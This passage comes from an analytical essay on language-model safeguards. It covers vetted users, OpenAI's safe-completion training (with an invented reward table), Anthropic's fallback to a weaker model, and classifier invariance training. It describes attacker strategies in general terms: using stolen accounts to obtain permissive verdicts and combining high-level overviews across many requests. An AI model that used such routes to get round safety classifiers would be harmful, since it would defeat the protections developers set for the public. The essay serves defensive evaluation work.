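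When users are vetted, an invariance requirement has to allow for the possibility that even two identical requests may deserve different verdicts. Vetting also lets a developer keep a wide safety margin for the public without shutting out every professional. But attackers can target the vetting itself, since a stolen or fraudulently obtained account would get the more permissive verdicts without any rewording.

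### Answers of graded detail

OpenAI's safe-completion training is meant to limit the information a reply reveals, so that less depends on how a request is worded. As an example of the older behaviour, Yuan and colleagues show OpenAI's o3 model answering a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks but refusing a blunter version of it.

Under the new method, the model first learns to choose between a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then rewards helpfulness multiplied by safety. Some invented scores for one risky request show how this works:

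| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial answer with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

The reward rules out full instructions, but in this example it is higher for the answer that slightly breaks the policy than for the one that follows it. Whether real training does the same depends on how heavily the safety grader penalises borderline answers.

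Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5 answered safely more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the researchers also compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal-trained model on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with illegal acts, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mild. Human reviewers, who judged without seeing OpenAI's policy, rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87 percent of the refusal-trained model's.

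The severity figures are the most direct evidence of what an attacker gains by crossing the boundary. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Grading therefore probably lowers the value of crossing the boundary on a single request.

Because the method replaces some refusals with overviews, an attacker might recover some of that value by sending many requests and combining the overviews. Yuan and colleagues scored each reply separately, on prompts from ordinary traffic, so their results don't show how much a determined attacker could collect.

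Anthropic grades its answers differently. When Fable's classifiers block a request, Anthropic sends it to a weaker model. This also reduces the difference between allowed and blocked requests, because a blocked user still gets an answer. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 ran on this fallback model, so the attackers got only what the weaker model could provide.

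### Tracing a failure to its training

No developer has publicly traced a bypass of a deployed safeguard to invariance training, including in the 2026 releases. The Amazon case is the nearest candidate, since the classifier accepted requests that may have looked like routine defensive work. But Anthropic has not explained why the old classifier accepted them. The cause could have been training on paraphrases, a gap in the constitution, too few examples of that kind of task, or a badly set threshold. If Anthropic's reading is right, the requests were also so close to harmless that accepting them may not have been an error.

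Outsiders can't settle the question from published descriptions. Sharma and colleagues sensibly omit some details of their method to protect the system, so readers don't have the list of transformations or any measure of how often those transformations changed a request's meaning.

Their experiment on the number of transformations comes closest to the necessary test. It measured whether training with more transformations helped classifiers catch disguised versions of plainly harmful requests. To prepare such evaluations, they compared an unguarded model's answers to the original and altered prompts, and discarded alterations when the answers no longer overlapped enough. This is the right way to test for over-sensitivity, but it removes many of the cases in which over-invariance could appear. A developer could keep those cases, have people label them under the policy, and run them through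 classifiers trained with few and many transformations. If invariance training makes classifiers miss changes that turn a harmless request into a harmful one, the classifier trained with more transformations should accept more of the requests that became harmful when altered.
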